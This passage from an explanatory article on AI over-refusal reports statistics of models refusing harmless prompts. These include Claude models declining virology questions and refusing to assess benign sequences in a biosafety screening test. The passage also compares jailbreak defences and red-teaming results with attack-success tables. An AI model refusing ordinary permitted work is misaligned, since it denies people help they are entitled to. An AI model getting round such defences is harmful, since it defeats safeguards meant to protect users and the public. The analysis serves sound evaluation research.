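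| Defence | Harmful requests (lower is safer) | Harmless questions (higher is better) | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 8.62 | 0 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 8.35 | 1.90 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 8.28 | 0.79 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 5.70 | −2.25 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 1.10 | −2.17 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | −1.97 |

Llama Guard, a filter that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, is by far the safest of the real defences but almost useless on harmless questions. A defence that refused everything would have scored slightly better. Reš and colleagues caution that Llama Guard's result may depend on their thresholds and implementation.

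A weakness of the composite is that refusing everything would rank above having no defence if the undefended model scored above 8.62 on a set of attacks. Some attacks in the study had a median score of 10 against undefended models.

### Safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts

XSTest is a widely used set of prompts for measuring over-refusal. Its 250 safe prompts resemble harmful ones, much as a question about killing a frozen computer program resembles one about killing a person. Another 200 prompts have similar wording but ask for something harmful. They test whether a model wrongly answers harmful requests, since a model could get a perfect score on the safe prompts by answering everything.

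Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, used both halves in November 2026. They also gave an automated attacker up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. They compared three defences on two small open models:

- The self-reminder adds a note after the user's message telling the model to decline harmful requests.
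- Spotlighting marks the message as data that the model should not obey.
- The layered defence does both, then has the model reread its answer and withhold it if it looks harmful.

| Model and defence | Attack success | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 74.3% | 9.6% | 88.5% |
| Qwen, self-reminder | 60.3% | 10.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen, spotlighting | 56.7% | 12.4% | 89.5% |
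| Qwen, layered | 45.0% | 19.6% | 90.0% |
| Llama, none | 47.7% | 8.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama, self-reminder | 16.3% | 22.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama, spotlighting | 31.3% | 13.6% | 95.0% |
| Llama, layered | 11.7% | 25.6% | 98.0% |

On Qwen, the self-reminder lowered attack success by 11.7 percentage points for each additional percentage point of safe prompts refused. The reduction was 6.3 points with spotlighting and 2.9 with the layered defence. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes "at a worsening rate".

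The self-reminder's rate of 11.7 on Qwen is based on only three extra refusals (27 safe prompts, up from 24), so three more would have halved it. The defences also rank differently on Llama, where the same calculation gives 2.1 for the self-reminder, 2.9 for spotlighting and 2.0 for the layered defence. A defence with a low rate can still be a good choice. If a successful attack and a refused safe prompt count equally, the layered defence has the lowest combined total on both models.

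Bayoumi and colleagues also found that the rereading step caused only 16 of the layered defence's 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama, although it accounted for most of the layered defence's advantage over a single input defence. Keeping that step and making the others less strict might therefore reduce false refusals.

They first tried to spare harmless users by applying defences only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. They then removed the classifier and accepted more false refusals.

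### Refusals in ordinary traffic

False refusals are more common on XSTest than in ordinary use, because its prompts are designed to provoke them. Developers can measure the rate on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets detailed answers to most questions in the domain.

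That version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic had deliberately put robustness first in this prototype, and Sharma and colleagues call the refusal rate impractically high. An improved version using the same rules refused about 1.74%, but the participants never attacked it directly.

The same paper reports a further version with rules about chemical weapons only. Automated attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against it, compared with 86% against the model without filters. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes these as refusals of harmless queries. Sharma and colleagues applied the rule of fixing a threshold on clean data to text. They set the thresholds to catch the largest share of attacks while capping false alarms on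 two collections of mostly harmless prompts.

A filter can raise the average refusal rate only slightly while refusing a few users much more often. If chemistry questions made up 0.3% of traffic, a filter could refuse every one of them and still keep the rise in the overall refusal rate within 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues find a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions.

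Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's next system flagged 0.05% of traffic over a month, which they compare with the earlier figure of 0.38%. But their own version of the earlier design flagged 0.073%, so most of the apparent fall doesn't come from the new design. The stronger evidence for the new design is that attackers found serious weaknesses about a quarter as often (0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019), while the refusal rate was also slightly lower.

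### Is over-refusal an acceptable price?

Some developers accept many false refusals where a mistake could be catastrophic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards sent almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model. Anthropic's tests had found that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make biological weapons help they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

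This is a reasonable argument for a high λ. Refusing a homework question does little harm, and the user still got an answer from the older model. But a high λ justifies a refusal only if the refusal prevents some harm, and an evaluator can't judge that from the refusal rate on dangerous requests alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, makes this point about BioTIER and reports results on both dangerous and harmless prompts.

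Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts. Models should refuse 398 of them for general users and answer the other 144. The table combines results from Marshall and colleagues, the Beam report, and SecureBio's November update, *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |
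| Beam | about 65% | 97.2% |
| Grok 4.7, early November 2026 | about 80% | 97–99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November 2026 | about 99% | 56.7% |

Within a week, Opus 5.5 began answering another 19% of the harmless prompts and still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. The refusals it dropped had added almost no safety on BioTIER. They may have added some elsewhere, because BioTIER uses direct questions and no jailbreaks. Anthropic made a similar change to Fable 5 in August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model.

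The remaining trade-off is harder to judge. Compared with Grok 4.7, the November version of Opus 5.5 prevents about 19 more answers per 100 hazardous requests and refuses about 41 more of every 100 harmless ones. If one biology request in 10,000 were hazardous, that would be roughly 22,000 harmless refusals for each hazardous answer prevented. The true number is probably much lower, because many of BioTIER's harmless prompts are deliberately close to the boundary with hazardous ones. Preventing an answer that helps somebody cause a pandemic might justify even 22,000 refusals, but few hazardous answers would do that.

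Refusing harmless prompts often hurts the people who work on the danger itself. Marshall and colleagues found that the harmless prompts refused by the strictest models clustered in topics close to the hazardous ones, such as virology and biosafety. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that, in a test of a single question, Opus 5.5 refused to research a laboratory method used in analysing patient samples. Several open models answered, and an expert graded two of their answers at 85%.

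Over-refusal can interfere with safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 100 stand-ins for toxin sequences and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Its detection rate and false alarm rate exclude these refusals, so they describe only the other 106 sequences.

Strict refusals also protect less when other models will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts. This weakens the case for over-refusal in an ordinary model more than in one like Fable 5, which Anthropic believes can provide help that other models can't.

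The objection supports accepting some false refusals in the most dangerous fields, especially when a new model has just gained a dangerous ability. Developers still need to measure these refusals to find the ones they can safely eliminate.

### Factual questions

A model may also decline a question because it doesn't know the answer. This case is closer to image classification, because a factual question usually has a correct answer.

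*Knowing When Not to Answer* tests models on scientific claims. It assumes a larger penalty for wrongly supporting a claim than for wrongly refuting it, and no penalty for abstaining. Under those penalties alone, no model could do better than one that always abstained. The paper avoids this by reporting selective risk together with coverage. It also separates abstaining from the verdict "not enough information", which is an answer and can be correct or incorrect.

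Another remedy is to give points for right answers. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions that Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. Scores range from −100 to 100. A model that always declines scores 0, which would have beaten nearly all the models tested at launch, because they gave more wrong answers than right ones. Only three scored above 0, though later models have done better.

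Many benchmarks have the opposite fault and count only right answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing, as in an exam with no penalty for mistakes. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. If the first declines the remaining 400, it scores 600. If the second guesses and gets 40 of them right, it scores 640, despite giving 360 wrong answers.

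| | Declines when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 640 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 360 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 64% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 60 | 28 |

The model that made 360 mistakes scores higher on accuracy, because declining earns no more credit than a wrong answer. Tramèr's requirement would encourage guessing here for the same reason.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

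> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point if t is 0.5, 3 points if t is 0.75 and 9 points if t is 0.9.

This is equivalent to Chow's cost of rejection with c = 1 − t. Setting t to 0 gives ordinary accuracy, under which guessing never lowers the score. As t approaches 1, the penalty for a mistake grows without limit, and a model that is never completely certain scores best by declining every question.
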